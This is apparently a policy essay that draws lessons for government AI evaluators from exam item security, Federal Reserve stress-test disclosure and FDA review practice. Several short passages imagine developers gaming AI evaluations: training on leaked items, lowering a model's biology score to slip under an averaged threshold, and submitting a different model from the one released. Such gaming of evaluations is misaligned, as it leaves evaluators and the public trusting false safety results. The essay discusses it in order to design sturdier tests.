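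In 1985 Sympson and Hetter proposed giving each question its own probability, *k*, that the computer will use it after selecting it. If the computer selects a question for a share *S* of candidates, then a share *S* × *k* of all candidates will see it. To keep the share who see it at or below a cap *r*, the test maker sets *k* = *r*/*S* when *S* is above the cap, and *k* = 1 otherwise.

If the computer selects a question for 60% of candidates and the cap is 20%, *k* is 0.20/0.60, or one third. Among 10,000 candidates, the computer selects the question 6,000 times. Each time, it uses a random number to determine whether the candidate gets the question. About 2,000 people get it, and the other 4,000 or so get the next-best question the computer moves on to.

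That makes the computer select the next-best question more often. If that question was already the first choice for another 15% of candidates, the computer may now select it for 55%, so it needs a *k* of about 0.36. Test makers therefore simulate thousands of candidates, adjust every *k* and repeat the simulation until no question exceeds the cap.

The method makes the exam slightly less precise, because many candidates get a second-best question. It also limits only a question's average exposure across all candidates. If the computer selects a hard question only for the strongest fifth, a 20% cap lets all of them see it, and they may well know one another. Later versions set a separate cap for each level of ability.

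ETS knew about the method when it launched the adaptive GRE. Its 1993 report *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* extends the method for such exams.

Testers can also plant questions to detect theft. They might include ten easy, unscored questions and list wrong answers to them in the answer key. An honest candidate will usually answer these questions correctly, while someone who has memorised a stolen key will give the planted answers. If an honest candidate has a 5% chance of picking each planted answer, the chance of picking six or more is about three in a million.

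AI developers may see a test's questions without seeing the answer key, so this trick would often fail to catch them. A state evaluator could instead put an invented fact in a task, such as the name of a software company that doesn't exist, and later check whether the developer's next model can reproduce it.

### How much advance knowledge is worth

An experiment at the University of Virginia directly measured the effect of leaked questions. Researchers split 93 students into three groups and tested them on 25 mathematics questions from an old GRE. Before the test, two of the groups spent 20 minutes studying 12 of the questions, one with the answers and one without.

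| Group | Average score on the 12 leaked questions | Average score on the other 13 | Average time per leaked question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw nothing beforehand | 7.7 | 6.9 | 77 seconds |
| Saw the questions | 8.6 | 7.1 | 33 seconds |
| Saw the questions and answers | 11.3 | 7.4 | 20 seconds |

The answers raised the third group's total from 58% to 75%, while the differences on the other 13 questions were not statistically significant. The students also worked unusually fast, which was another sign that they had the answers. An evaluator could similarly check whether an AI model finishes a task in unusually few steps, which might happen if it had learned the task in training.

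Students seem to gain very little from studying an old version of a test before taking a different one. Stricker (1982), in *Test Disclosure and Retest Performance on the Scholastic Aptitude Test*, followed three random samples of students who took the SAT in May 1981 and again in October. Two groups received the questions and answers from May, and the third received nothing. Their October scores were much the same. Some students may not have studied the material they were sent, but Stricker also found no difference among those most likely to have used it.

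Publishing more material can reduce its value to each student. Angelis, Hale and Thibodeau (1980), in *Effects of Item Disclosure on TOEFL Performance*, studied an English exam for foreign students. Disclosure helped students who received six old test forms more than those who received 12, apparently because both groups spent the same time studying. Haney therefore thought the AAMC might be able to reuse its questions. Stocking, Ward and Potenza (1997), in *Simulating the Use of Disclosed Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, considered filling large pools with questions already public.

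A much larger effect appeared in 2002, when ETS found Asian-language websites offering questions still in use on the computerised GRE. Average scores had risen by 100 points in China and 50 in South Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800, with no suspicious change in more than 40 other countries, according to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002). In an older study, people who retook the GRE once gained about 25 points. Government Technology adds that only verbal scores rose sharply in the 2002 case.

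ETS didn't know how many people had used the websites. But if each of them gained 200 points, half of China's candidates must have used the sites to raise the average by 100. ETS went back to paper exams in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. In the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes*, a graduate in Beijing said that most people studied for themselves. The averages suggest that cheating was more common than the graduate claimed, but the return to paper also left honest candidates with two exam dates instead of testing throughout the year.

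### Making different forms comparable

When test makers replace questions, one version of an exam may be harder than another. They correct for this by equating, or adjusting scores so that, for example, 500 on one year's version represents the same ability as 500 on another's. A common method uses anchor items, a small set of questions that appears in both versions. New York's law covers only questions that count towards the score, so a test maker can keep unscored anchors secret.

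Suppose two groups take different 80-question forms with the same 20 anchor items.

| Group | Average on the anchor items | Average on the main form |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, form X | 12 | 54 |
| Autumn, form Y | 13 | 50 |

The autumn group did better on the anchors, so it is probably more able. If an extra point on the anchors usually goes with three extra points on form X, the autumn group would have averaged about 57 on form X. It averaged 50 on form Y, so form Y is about 7 points harder, and the test maker adds 7 points to each form Y score. Full methods also adjust for differences in the spread of scores.

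Leaked anchors can distort everyone's result. If cheating raises the autumn group's anchor average from 13 to 14, the calculation predicts 60 on form X and adds 10 points to each score instead of 7, so even honest candidates get 3 points they didn't earn. Gilmer (1989), in *The Effects of Test Disclosure on Equated Scores and Pass Rates*, simulated such leaks by inserting correct answers into some candidates' papers. In later simulations, leaks had a large effect on equated scores.

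Equating can also go wrong without cheating. The College Board corrected 15,500 results from November 1997 after mistakes in equating two SAT subject exams, according to Education Week (1998). Officials, rather than candidates, found the mistakes during a statistical review.

### What a state evaluator could borrow

Practice sets would be the easiest technique to copy. A state evaluator could send every developer the same sample tasks, tools and scoring rules on the same day. It could also turn a leaked test into practice material, as the AAMC did after somebody disclosed an MCAT form without permission. The AAMC offered the form to anyone as a practice test, so the people who had seen it early lost their advantage.

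But practice would probably help an AI model more than it helps a student. Students with 12 old forms ran out of study time, while a developer can train a model on thousands of variations of each sample. The practice tasks should therefore show the test's format without sharing solutions with the scored tasks.

AI evaluators could also retire test tasks, and New York's rules for small exams suggest a schedule. An evaluator could publish one retired set of hacking tasks every few years and let outsiders look for faults, as students did with the pyramid question. Retired tasks on biological weapons may still be dangerous to publish, so cleared outside experts would have to check those.

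Anchors may work even better for AI models than for people, because a saved model doesn't learn between tests as last year's exam candidates would. An evaluator can keep several open-weight models on its own machines and run them on both the old and new tasks. If the same models score 10 points lower on the new set, that set is about 10 points harder for them, and no developer has seen either set in the process. Correcting scores by this difference might still be wrong for a much stronger model, because tasks that are equally hard for old models may not be equally hard for new ones.

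The statistical methods used for large exams can't be applied to tests of a few AI models, because so few models give only a rough estimate of how hard a question is. If 1,000 candidates try a question and 60% answer it correctly, the standard error of that percentage is about 1.5 percentage points. With five independent models, it is about 22 points. Running one model a hundred times shows how often that model succeeds, but gives little information about how hard the task is for other models.

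Exposure caps fail for the same reason. With five developers, a 20% cap would allow each task to go to only one of them, so the evaluator couldn't compare any two companies on the same task. With a higher cap, several companies could log the same task.

Replacing test material is also far more expensive per candidate for AI evaluators than for admissions exams. If an expert needs two weeks to build a hacking task, one person would need about eight years to build 200. The College Board could spread the cost of a new version of its exam over hundreds of thousands of students, while an evaluator might use its new tasks to test only five companies' models.

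## US bank stress tests: whether to publish the examiner's model

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tests how large banks would fare in a recession. It uses much the same formulas each year, whereas exam writers can replace questions that candidates have seen. Banks want the Fed to project small losses, much as AI developers may want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. Until October 2025, the Fed kept many details of its formulas secret so that banks could not adjust their business to suit them.

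### From an imagined recession to a capital requirement

Congress required the tests after the financial crisis of 2007–09. Each year the Federal Reserve writes a scenario, an imagined recession with set paths for unemployment, house prices and other variables. The Fed's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains that 21 component models combine this scenario with data from each bank to project the bank's revenue and losses over nine quarters. The models are formulas, and many of their coefficients come from historical data. They assume the bank's balance sheet doesn't change, so a bank can't pass by planning to lend less in the recession.

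Since 2020 the results have helped to set each bank's capital requirement, the cushion of shareholders' money it must keep to absorb losses. The Fed measures how far the bank's capital ratio falls from its starting point to its lowest point in the imagined recession, then adds four quarters of planned dividends. If a bank's capital falls from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets (a total that counts riskier assets more heavily) and its planned dividends equal 0.5%, it must hold 3.5% on top of the basic minimum. For a bank with $500 billion of such assets, that is an extra $17.5 billion.

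The Fed has long published its scenarios, but too late for banks to exploit them. It announced the scenario by 15 February and tested each bank's balance sheet as of the previous 31 December. The formulas need more protection because they change little from year to year, so a bank that knows them can rearrange its loans before the next test.

### How the Fed came to publish its models

Before 2019 the Fed gave only a broad description of its models. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks that the test captured poorly. In 2019 the Fed released some equations and key variables, and showed how its models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios.

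Banks complained that they could prepare carefully and still face an unexpected, costly failure. In December 2024 the American Bankers Association, the Bank Policy Institute, the Ohio Bankers League and other business groups sued. They argued that the secrecy broke the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*. That law generally requires federal agencies to publish proposed rules and consider public comments before they take effect. The banks had a serious argument, because the models helped determine a binding requirement worth billions of dollars to each of them. An AI developer would have a weaker case against AISI, because AISI's results don't bind anyone.

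The Fed had announced that month that it would seek comment on its models. FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, later regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

On 24 October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose the new system, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025). The Fed published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models, along with their known limitations and the alternatives it had considered. It proposed to update this documentation every year, to answer substantive comments on any important change before making it, and to publish each year's scenarios for comment.

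To make time for those comments, the Fed proposed testing balance sheets as of 30 September instead of 31 December. The earlier date could also still prevent banks from tuning their balance sheets to the scenario. The Fed released its draft scenarios for 2026 in late October, and if it keeps to that timetable, banks will see each scenario too late to change the balance sheet being tested.

The Fed expected publication to increase accountability and confidence that the test was fair. It also hoped that academics, analysts and banks would find ways to improve the models, that banks would plan their capital better, and that investors would understand each bank's risks. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Fed governor Waller (2025) supports publication for similar reasons. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, adds that secrecy prevents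 independent checks of the models' accuracy. Using data from the 2008 crisis, he argues that inaccurate models could lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places.

In February 2026 the board froze the existing capital buffers until 2027 to consider the comments first (Bloomberg Government, *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams*, 2026). In the June test, the banks' total capital fell by less than in any year since 2020, but the result changed no bank's buffer (Campbell, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, 2026).

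The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. They largely follow the proposals, according to *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn). Two provisions came from the public comments (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*). From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest annual results. It is waiting until then so that both results come from models on which the public has commented.

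The Fed expects its changes to reduce the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging two years of results would do this on its own if each year's result were independent of the others. Without averaging, the buffer changes by the difference between this year's result and last year's. When two years are averaged, last year's result counts in both averages and cancels out, so the buffer changes by half the difference between this year's result and the one from two years ago. But averaging makes the buffer respond more slowly when a bank takes on new risks.

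### The dissenter's case against disclosure

Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the final rules, helped run the first stress tests at the Treasury in 2009. His main worry is gaming, in which a bank improves its result without reducing its risk. Suppose the Fed's model projects a 4% loss on one kind of loan that would really lose 8%, and correctly projects a 6% loss on another kind. A bank that moves $50 billion from the second kind to the first lowers its projected losses by $1 billion but raises its real losses by the same amount.

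Supervisors could look for such shifts. One official quoted by GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers, said supervisors would closely monitor changes in banks' portfolios and make sure banks held enough capital. This safeguard is useful, but it works only if supervisors recognise a risk that their own model has missed.

In an April 2025 dissent published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr also argued that banks would use their comments to object to parts of the models that raise their requirements and keep quiet about parts that underestimate losses, which he called a "one-way ratchet". Suppose the models contain ten errors that each add 0.1 percentage points to a bank's buffer and ten that each subtract the same amount. If banks get six of the first ten corrected and nobody reports the others, the buffer ends up 0.6 percentage points too low. Independent researchers could report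 the errors that favour banks, but they have less money at stake and usually less data.

A model may also go out of date if changing it requires a long public process. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned that the test could become an "ossified exercise" offering "illusory comfort". When the board froze the buffers in February, Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, presented the freeze as proof that the test had begun to ossify. The freeze shows that consultation can delay the use of new results, but a one-time delay while the system changes is weaker evidence that the test will stagnate permanently.

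Barr has also pointed to the earlier stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. Their regulator had published its model in a rule. A 2015 study by the economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator never updated the model's coefficients while the rule was in force. The test badly underestimated the losses of the housing crash, and the government took control of both companies in 2008. Publication may have made the model harder to update, but the regulator had also assumed too small a fall in house prices, which secrecy would not have corrected.

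Barr proposes that the Fed stop using the test to set capital requirements, Banking Dive reports. The Fed could then change its models and scenarios freely to look for new dangers. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, also wants a flexible test that supervisors can use to uncover weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would have less reason to game such a test, but they might also take a bad result less seriously.

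### Why secrecy can deter good investments as well as bad ones

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) shows mathematically that keeping the regulator's model secret can make banks more careful, but can also make them too careful. In the analysis, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one, and it knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only an imperfect estimate of that value, which represents the output of its stress test model.

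The bank prefers the risky asset whatever it would be worth in a crisis, because the bank doesn't bear the full cost to society of a bad outcome. The regulator wants the bank to buy the asset only if it would keep enough of its value. A bank with the safe asset always passes, while a bank with the risky asset passes only if the regulator's estimate reaches a pass mark. A bank that fails has to switch to the safe asset and also suffers a loss, such as a fall in its share price.

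If the regulator reveals its estimate beforehand, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even if it knows the estimate is wrong. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank might fail, so it buys the risky asset only if *pu* ≥ (1 − *p*)*c*, where *p* is its chance of passing, *u* its extra profit from the risky asset and *c* the cost of failing.

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, the earlier draft by Leitner and Williams (2020), has an example that can be filled in with numbers. The safe asset always pays $100 million. The risky one pays $200 million in normal times. In a crisis, which has a 20% chance of happening, a good risky asset pays $80 million and a bad one pays $20 million. Either one leaves the bank short of cash, which costs the rest of society $350 million.

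The bank's average extra profit is therefore $76 million on a good asset (0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 80 − 100) and $64 million on a bad one. Society's expected loss from a crisis is $70 million (0.2 × 350), so on net society gains $6 million from a good asset and loses $6 million from a bad one. Suppose half of the risky assets are good, and the regulator's test passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

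| Bank's cost of failing | Society's average gain if the regulator reveals its estimate | Society's average gain if the estimate is secret |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $100 million | $1.5 million | $2.4 million |
| $400 million | $1.5 million | $0 |

If failing the test costs a bank $100 million, secrecy works well. A bank with a bad asset would lose about $51 million on average by taking the test with it (0.3 × 64 − 0.7 × 100), so it chooses the safe asset. A bank with a good asset would gain about $41 million, so it takes the risk. At $10 million, the cost of failure is too low to deter any bank. At $400 million, it deters even a bank with a good asset from buying it, and disclosure is better.

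The regulator can solve that last problem by making the test easier. If the test passes 90% of good assets and 50% of bad ones, the bank facing a $400 million penalty will buy good assets and still avoid bad ones. Society then gains $2.7 million on average, more than in any row of the table. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator free to set the pass mark always does better by revealing nothing than by revealing everything.

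Disclosure can be better than secrecy when the regulator has to use one pass mark for very different banks. Suppose half the banks face a $10 million penalty for failing, and the other half are so afraid of failing that they buy a risky asset only if they are certain to pass. Under secrecy, the second half never buys the asset, and the first half behaves as it would under disclosure. Society would gain $1.5 million from every bank under disclosure, but under secrecy it gains that amount only from each bank in the first half.

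A regulator can also reveal part of what it knows. It might tell a bank only when the regulator's estimate is very high, so that a bank that hears nothing becomes more cautious. Suppose failing costs $25 million, and half of all good assets but only 5% of bad ones get a very high estimate. Under full secrecy, a bank with a bad asset would still take the risk. Under partial disclosure, a bank that hears nothing knows that a bad asset has only about a 26% chance of passing, so it chooses the safe asset. Society's gain rises from $1.5 million to $2.25 million, because the bank now buys a bad asset only after a very high estimate. According to the published paper, some disclosure may be best when banks have a large appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little damage.

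The theory simplifies the real test in ways that matter. The Fed now adjusts a bank's capital requirement up or down instead of only passing or failing it, so a surprise usually costs the bank some profit but doesn't force it to sell an asset. The theory also includes only one bank, while real banks might copy one another. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) warns that even the Fed's hypothetical loan portfolios of 2019 could lead many banks to make the same investments, because the banks would know how the Fed treats those investments. One shock could then hurt all those banks at once.

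### How secret the models were and whether banks gamed them

Banks could learn a lot about the models from the published results. In 2015 Glasserman and Tangirala found that results had become more predictable over four rounds of stress tests. For banks that took part in both 2013 and 2014, projected losses in the two years were almost perfectly correlated. Losses under the different scenarios in the 2014 test were also highly correlated. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested that more varied scenarios would reveal more.

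Their finding weakens the arguments on both sides. If a bank could predict its losses from last year's, secrecy gave less protection against gaming than the Fed hoped, and banks faced less uncertainty than they claimed. But a bank's buffer also depends on its projected revenue and the severity of the scenario, so it can change a lot even when losses are predictable, especially if the bank is entering a new business and has no past results to go by.

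There is less evidence that banks moved money into assets whose risks the models underestimate. The 2020 draft cites studies showing that stress tests affected how much banks lent and how they divided their lending between safe and risky loans. These studies don't establish gaming, because a bank that cuts its riskiest loans after a bad result may be doing what the Fed wants. The draft also cites evidence that uncertainty about mortgage rules led banks to lend less, which supports the banks' complaint but concerns a different regulation.

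To detect gaming, researchers would have to identify loans that lose more than the Fed's model projects and check whether banks bought more of them after the model became public. They can now do part of this work because the Fed has published the model's coefficients. The good results of June 2026 don't show whether banks gamed the test, since banks may have had stronger finances or faced an easier scenario that year.

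### Publishing the rules of an AI test without the tasks

An AI developer can face the same choice as the bank. Suppose a company builds a feature that helps hospital laboratories find mistakes in their experiments, but can't tell whether a government's biology test will treat it as dangerous. If the feature would earn $20 million and a failed test would cost $180 million in delays, the company will include the feature only if it is at least 90% sure of passing. It may therefore drop a harmless feature. A larger rival that would lose only $20 million needs to be 50% sure, so the same secret test puts more pressure on the smaller company.

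If both companies knew exactly what the test covered, they could include the feature with confidence. But they could also block only the dangerous topics that the test covers.

Secrecy is less useful if developers don't know how dangerous their own models are. In the theory, it helps because the bank knows its asset's true value and acts on that knowledge for fear of failing the test. A bank that knew no more than the regulator's average estimate would buy either every risky asset or none, so secrecy would benefit society no more than disclosure would. A developer probably knows its safeguards' weaknesses better than a state evaluator does, but a model's new hacking abilities may surprise them both.

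Barr has compared disclosing the stress test to giving students a test in advance, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. The comparison fits AI test items better than the Fed's models. A bank that knows the formulas must still change its investments to get a better result, which costs money and leaves a record that examiners can inspect. A developer that has the test items can train a model on them cheaply, and the evaluator may never find out.

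AI evaluators could therefore publish their scoring rules without the items, which would let outsiders object to a bad rule before it affected anyone.

Even a published scoring rule can be gamed if it is badly designed. Suppose an evaluator averages the results on 50 hacking tasks and 50 biology tasks, and treats an average of 50% or more as dangerous. A model that solves 70% of the hacking tasks and 40% of the biology tasks scores 55%. Its developer could reduce the biology result to 25%, bringing the average to 47.5%, without making the model worse at hacking. Separate limits for hacking and biology would prevent this.

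Evaluators could also borrow the Fed's timing by taking a fixed copy of each developer's model before releasing the tasks, so that developers couldn't prepare that version for the tasks. But rival developers launch their models at different times, so a company that submitted its model in June would have to wait for a competitor's September submission before it could see the tasks. The evaluator would also need new tasks for every round.

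## The US Food and Drug Administration: advice and review for rival companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Its process is almost the opposite of a secret test, because the company runs the clinical trial itself and can agree with the FDA beforehand on what to measure and what result would count as success. The FDA privately advises competing companies in this way, so it has had to find ways to help one without harming the others, and it has sometimes failed badly.

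### Agreeing the test in advance

Companies get much of this advice in formal meetings. *Meeting With FDA*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, says that for a stalled project, the FDA should schedule a Type A meeting within 30 days of the request. The agency has 60 days to schedule a Type B meeting, which covers milestones such as the end of mid-stage trials. A company normally gets one of each kind of Type B meeting per application, unless the FDA has designated its drug a breakthrough therapy. *FDA guidance on formal meetings adds new categories, timelines* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports that the agency proposed rules that year for two newer types of meeting, one for narrow questions and one for novel technologies.

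The FDA has published standard procedures for requesting, preparing and documenting these meetings. The company sends its questions in advance, and the FDA sends preliminary answers before the meeting and official minutes afterwards. A start-up can therefore find out how to ask for help without knowing anyone at the agency.

A company can request a Special Protocol Assessment for the most important studies. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment* describes this as a process for reaching agreement on a study's design and size. According to CenterWatch's *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*, the agreement also covers the statistical analysis and the endpoints, which are the outcomes that decide whether the trial has succeeded. The FDA's *Special Protocol Assessment Guidance*, an earlier version, gives the agency 45 days to assess a plan. If the two sides can't agree,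 the company can fix the problems before running the trial or run it anyway.

An agreement gives a company some protection if the FDA changes its mind. The FDA can still withdraw over a "substantial scientific issue", but it has told industry that it does so less than 1% of the time, according to Pink Sheet's *Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars, Not Much Clarity*. It withdrew from its agreement with the drug maker Amarin, whose trial measured triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA had decided that lowering triglycerides was no longer acceptable evidence of a lower risk of heart disease.

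### Why knowing the question doesn't give away the answer

Suppose a company tests a heart drug on 4,000 patients. Half get the drug, half get a placebo, and the endpoint is a heart attack within three years. If 10% of the placebo group have a heart attack and the drug cuts the risk to 7%, the trial has about a 93% chance of finding a statistically significant benefit. If the drug does nothing, the chance is about 2.5%, however long the company has known the design, because that knowledge can't make an ineffective drug prevent heart attacks. An AI developer that knows the test items, by contrast, can train its model to answer them.

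Most large trials are also blinded, meaning neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. Otherwise a hopeful doctor might record a borderline symptom differently for a treated patient.

The company could still gain by choosing its endpoint after seeing the data. If it measured ten unrelated outcomes and reported the best one, a useless drug would appear to work about 22% of the time. Fixing one endpoint beforehand prevents this problem, which also arises when a developer picks the best of several model variants on Chatbot Arena.

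Agreeing on a measure in advance helps less if the measure is poor. A company has good reason to propose an endpoint that is easy to improve, or to compare its drug with a weak alternative, so the FDA's reviewers have to judge a trial's design as carefully as its result.

### Private advice and public guidance

Federal law protects trial designs, which can reveal years of expensive work. *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the FDA may not publicly disclose an applicant's trade secrets or confidential commercial information. When someone requests records that may contain such information, the agency must let the company object before releasing them. FDA regulations also generally forbid the agency to reveal that an unapproved application exists, unless that is already public, according to Dickos and Butler (2026)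 in *CRL Release Update*.

But the reviewers can't forget what they learned from one company when they advise another. Suppose three companies separately find that a common memory test gives unreliable results in patients over 80. The FDA can't tell a fourth company about its rivals' trials, but it can publish guidance recommending a different test for that age group. BIO (2025), the biotechnology industry's trade association, says one of the main purposes of guidance is to give companies clear expectations. Guidance isn't binding, so a company with a good reason can propose another method.

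Guidance takes time to write, and in the meantime the companies that have already met with the FDA keep their advantage. When only one company works on a disease, competitors can also guess whose trial prompted the new guidance.

### Whether to publish rejections

When the FDA can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. The agency long treated these letters as confidential if the drug was still unapproved. In July 2025 it published more than 200 letters about drugs that it had since approved, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics*. On 4 September it released 89 letters about applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn, and announced that it would publish future letters promptly.

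The best argument for publishing rejection letters is that companies' own accounts of them are unreliable. In 2015 FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases, which mentioned only 93 of the 687 reasons for rejection, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) argues that such omissions can mislead patients and investors. Publication may also help competitors avoid repeating a failed approach, which could spare patients a pointless trial.

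The companies object that a competitor gets this lesson free after another company has paid for it. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. Dickos and Butler report the firm's finding that at least 36 of 127 published letters about unapproved drugs concerned applications that nobody had publicly disclosed before. In four letters the FDA had left in detailed criticism of clinical trials, which the firm called highly sensitive. The firm mainly asked the FDA to notify companies and let them object before it published letters.

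I'd separate two questions here.

Giving companies a chance to object seems a modest request, and it would help the FDA remove trade secrets. It wouldn't settle whether competitors should learn about a failed trial at all. That question is harder because the information that helps a rival most may also protect the next group of patients.

Removing secrets also takes staff. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier FDA commissioner, wrote that he had decided against publishing the letters because of the work involved, regardless of industry's views. The agency has since struggled to keep a steady policy. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reported that the agency stopped publishing after the petition, then posted 14 letters in July, days after confirming the pause. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*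 that the agency appeared to have stopped again by 12 November.

### The generic drug scandal

In the late 1980s, some generic drug companies paid FDA staff for a better place in the review queue. Generic drugs are copies of medicines whose patents have expired, and the first copy on the market can earn a lot before others arrive. If copies of a drug bring in $40 million a year, a company that sells the only copy for three months makes $10 million in sales.

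In 1987, the generic drug maker Mylan hired private investigators because it couldn't understand why its approvals were so slow. They searched the rubbish of Charles Chang, a supervisor in the FDA's generic drugs division, and found evidence of gifts from a competitor, American Therapeutics. American Therapeutics later pleaded guilty to giving Chang more than $20,000 in furniture, computers and holidays, according to Pink Sheet. By July 1989, investigators had implicated seven of the division's 30 chemists and consumer information officers in taking or accepting offers of illegal gifts, according to Pink Sheet's *GENERIC DRUG PROBE INCLUDES TWO MORE FDAers BEING INVESTIGATED BY US ATTORNEY*.

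An FDA employee also sold confidential drug formulas to other firms, according to Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014), written by a former FDA official who dealt with the congressional investigators. Some companies falsified their data, and Vitarine submitted a brand-name drug for testing in place of its own copy. An AI developer might similarly submit a different model from the one it plans to release.

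Some of the favouritism may have involved no bribe. Chang testified that he "sometimes tried to help some of the smaller companies" by giving their applications to faster reviewers, according to Pink Sheet's *MYLAN DIAZEPAM APPROVAL WAS DELAYED BY FDA*. Mylan's chairman testified that the division had delayed one of Mylan's drugs to give a new company, Able Labs, an earlier start. Mylan was not a neutral witness, but the complaint is serious even if the officials meant well, because an official who privately helps the weakest competitor is still deciding who gets to sell first.

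Chang pleaded guilty to taking more than $78,000 in illegal gifts. According to Pink Sheet, he was sentenced to a year of work release, a $10,000 fine and 1,000 hours of community service, and two other chemists got 30 days of work release. In all, prosecutors won convictions against 22 companies and 70 people from industry and the FDA, and fines totaled $50 million, according to Lachman Consultants' *Whoda Thunk* (2014).

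The FDA adopted an Application Integrity Policy, which lets it stop the scientific review of a company's applications while it checks whether the data are reliable. Its generics office also began reviewing applications in the order they arrived, with stated exceptions. Congress passed the *Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992*, which lets the government debar people convicted of certain crimes from working for a drug company in any capacity. Lachman Consultants thinks this covers even jobs such as cutting the grass.

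By November 2025 the FDA had issued 150 debarments related to drug applications, according to Lachman Consultants' *Debarments Continue* (2025). The agency has been much more lenient with companies. More than 15 years after the debarment law passed, minority staff of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations found that the FDA had never debarred a generic drug company.

### Bracco and the two tracks

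Regulators can also treat rivals unequally when nobody takes a bribe. In *Bracco Diagnostics v. Shalala* (1997), several companies sued over injectable products that use tiny bubbles to make ultrasound images clearer. The FDA was reviewing their products as drugs but treating a similar one from Molecular Biosystems as a medical device, which faced easier requirements.

The federal district court in Washington accepted that the FDA could probably choose either category, but said it had to treat similar products alike unless it had a good reason not to. It could not send them down "two separate tracks, one more treacherous than the other". The court halted the reviews until the FDA had dealt with the companies' complaints, and the agency then decided to regulate all the products as drugs.

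The same principle would allow a state evaluator to treat AI models differently when it can explain why. CAISI had such a reason when it tested Chinese models without filters. An evaluator would find it harder to justify giving one of two similar closed models twice the token budget. But a developer in the American system would struggle to prove such unequal treatment because the benchmark is classified.

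### Faster review for selected companies

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, promising to cut review time from 10–12 months to one or two. According to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, a product had to serve at least one of five priorities: responding to a public health crisis, developing an innovative therapy, meeting a large unmet medical need, making medicines in the United States, or making medicines affordable. A company with a voucher also got more contact with FDA staff and could submit its application in parts, but it couldn't sell the voucher.

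The first nine companies received vouchers in October 2025, and the total later reached 22. Many drugs could meet at least one of the programme's broad priorities, so the published criteria don't explain why one company received a voucher and its competitor didn't. Representative Jake Auchincloss called the programme "shrouded in secrecy", according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. The AI order's selection of trusted partners has a similar weakness, since it has no published criteria.

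Critics also suspected political favours. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, found that 10 of the 22 drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. This could have happened without favouritism, because large companies have more drugs to submit and affordability was one of the official priorities. But the finding means a company could improve its place in the queue by negotiating with politicians about something other than the evidence for its drug. CSPI adds that senior agency leaders took part in choosing the drugs and in discussing their approval.

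Speeding up one company's review can also delay the others. If a team reviews one drug a month and ten are waiting, moving the last one to the front delays each of the other nine by a month. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, objected to the short deadline itself and called it almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

In the programme's defence, voucher drugs had to meet the same legal standards as any other, and the usual FDA centre made the final decision. A voucher didn't guarantee approval, since the agency rejected Disc's rare-disease drug bitopertin after a shortened review, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. McGovern reports that several drugs were approved at least eight months sooner, which matters a great deal to patients with no other treatment.

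By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs but had awarded no vouchers since the commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the programme and that career scientists were again overseeing the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. The health department replied that the pilot was continuing while the FDA considered comments from a public hearing in June.

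### What an AI evaluator could copy

Written meeting records would be the easiest practice to adopt. AISI could keep minutes of every meeting with a developer, give the company a copy and let an independent auditor compare the advice each company received. It could also offer every developer the same basic set of meetings for each model, as the FDA does with its Type B meetings.

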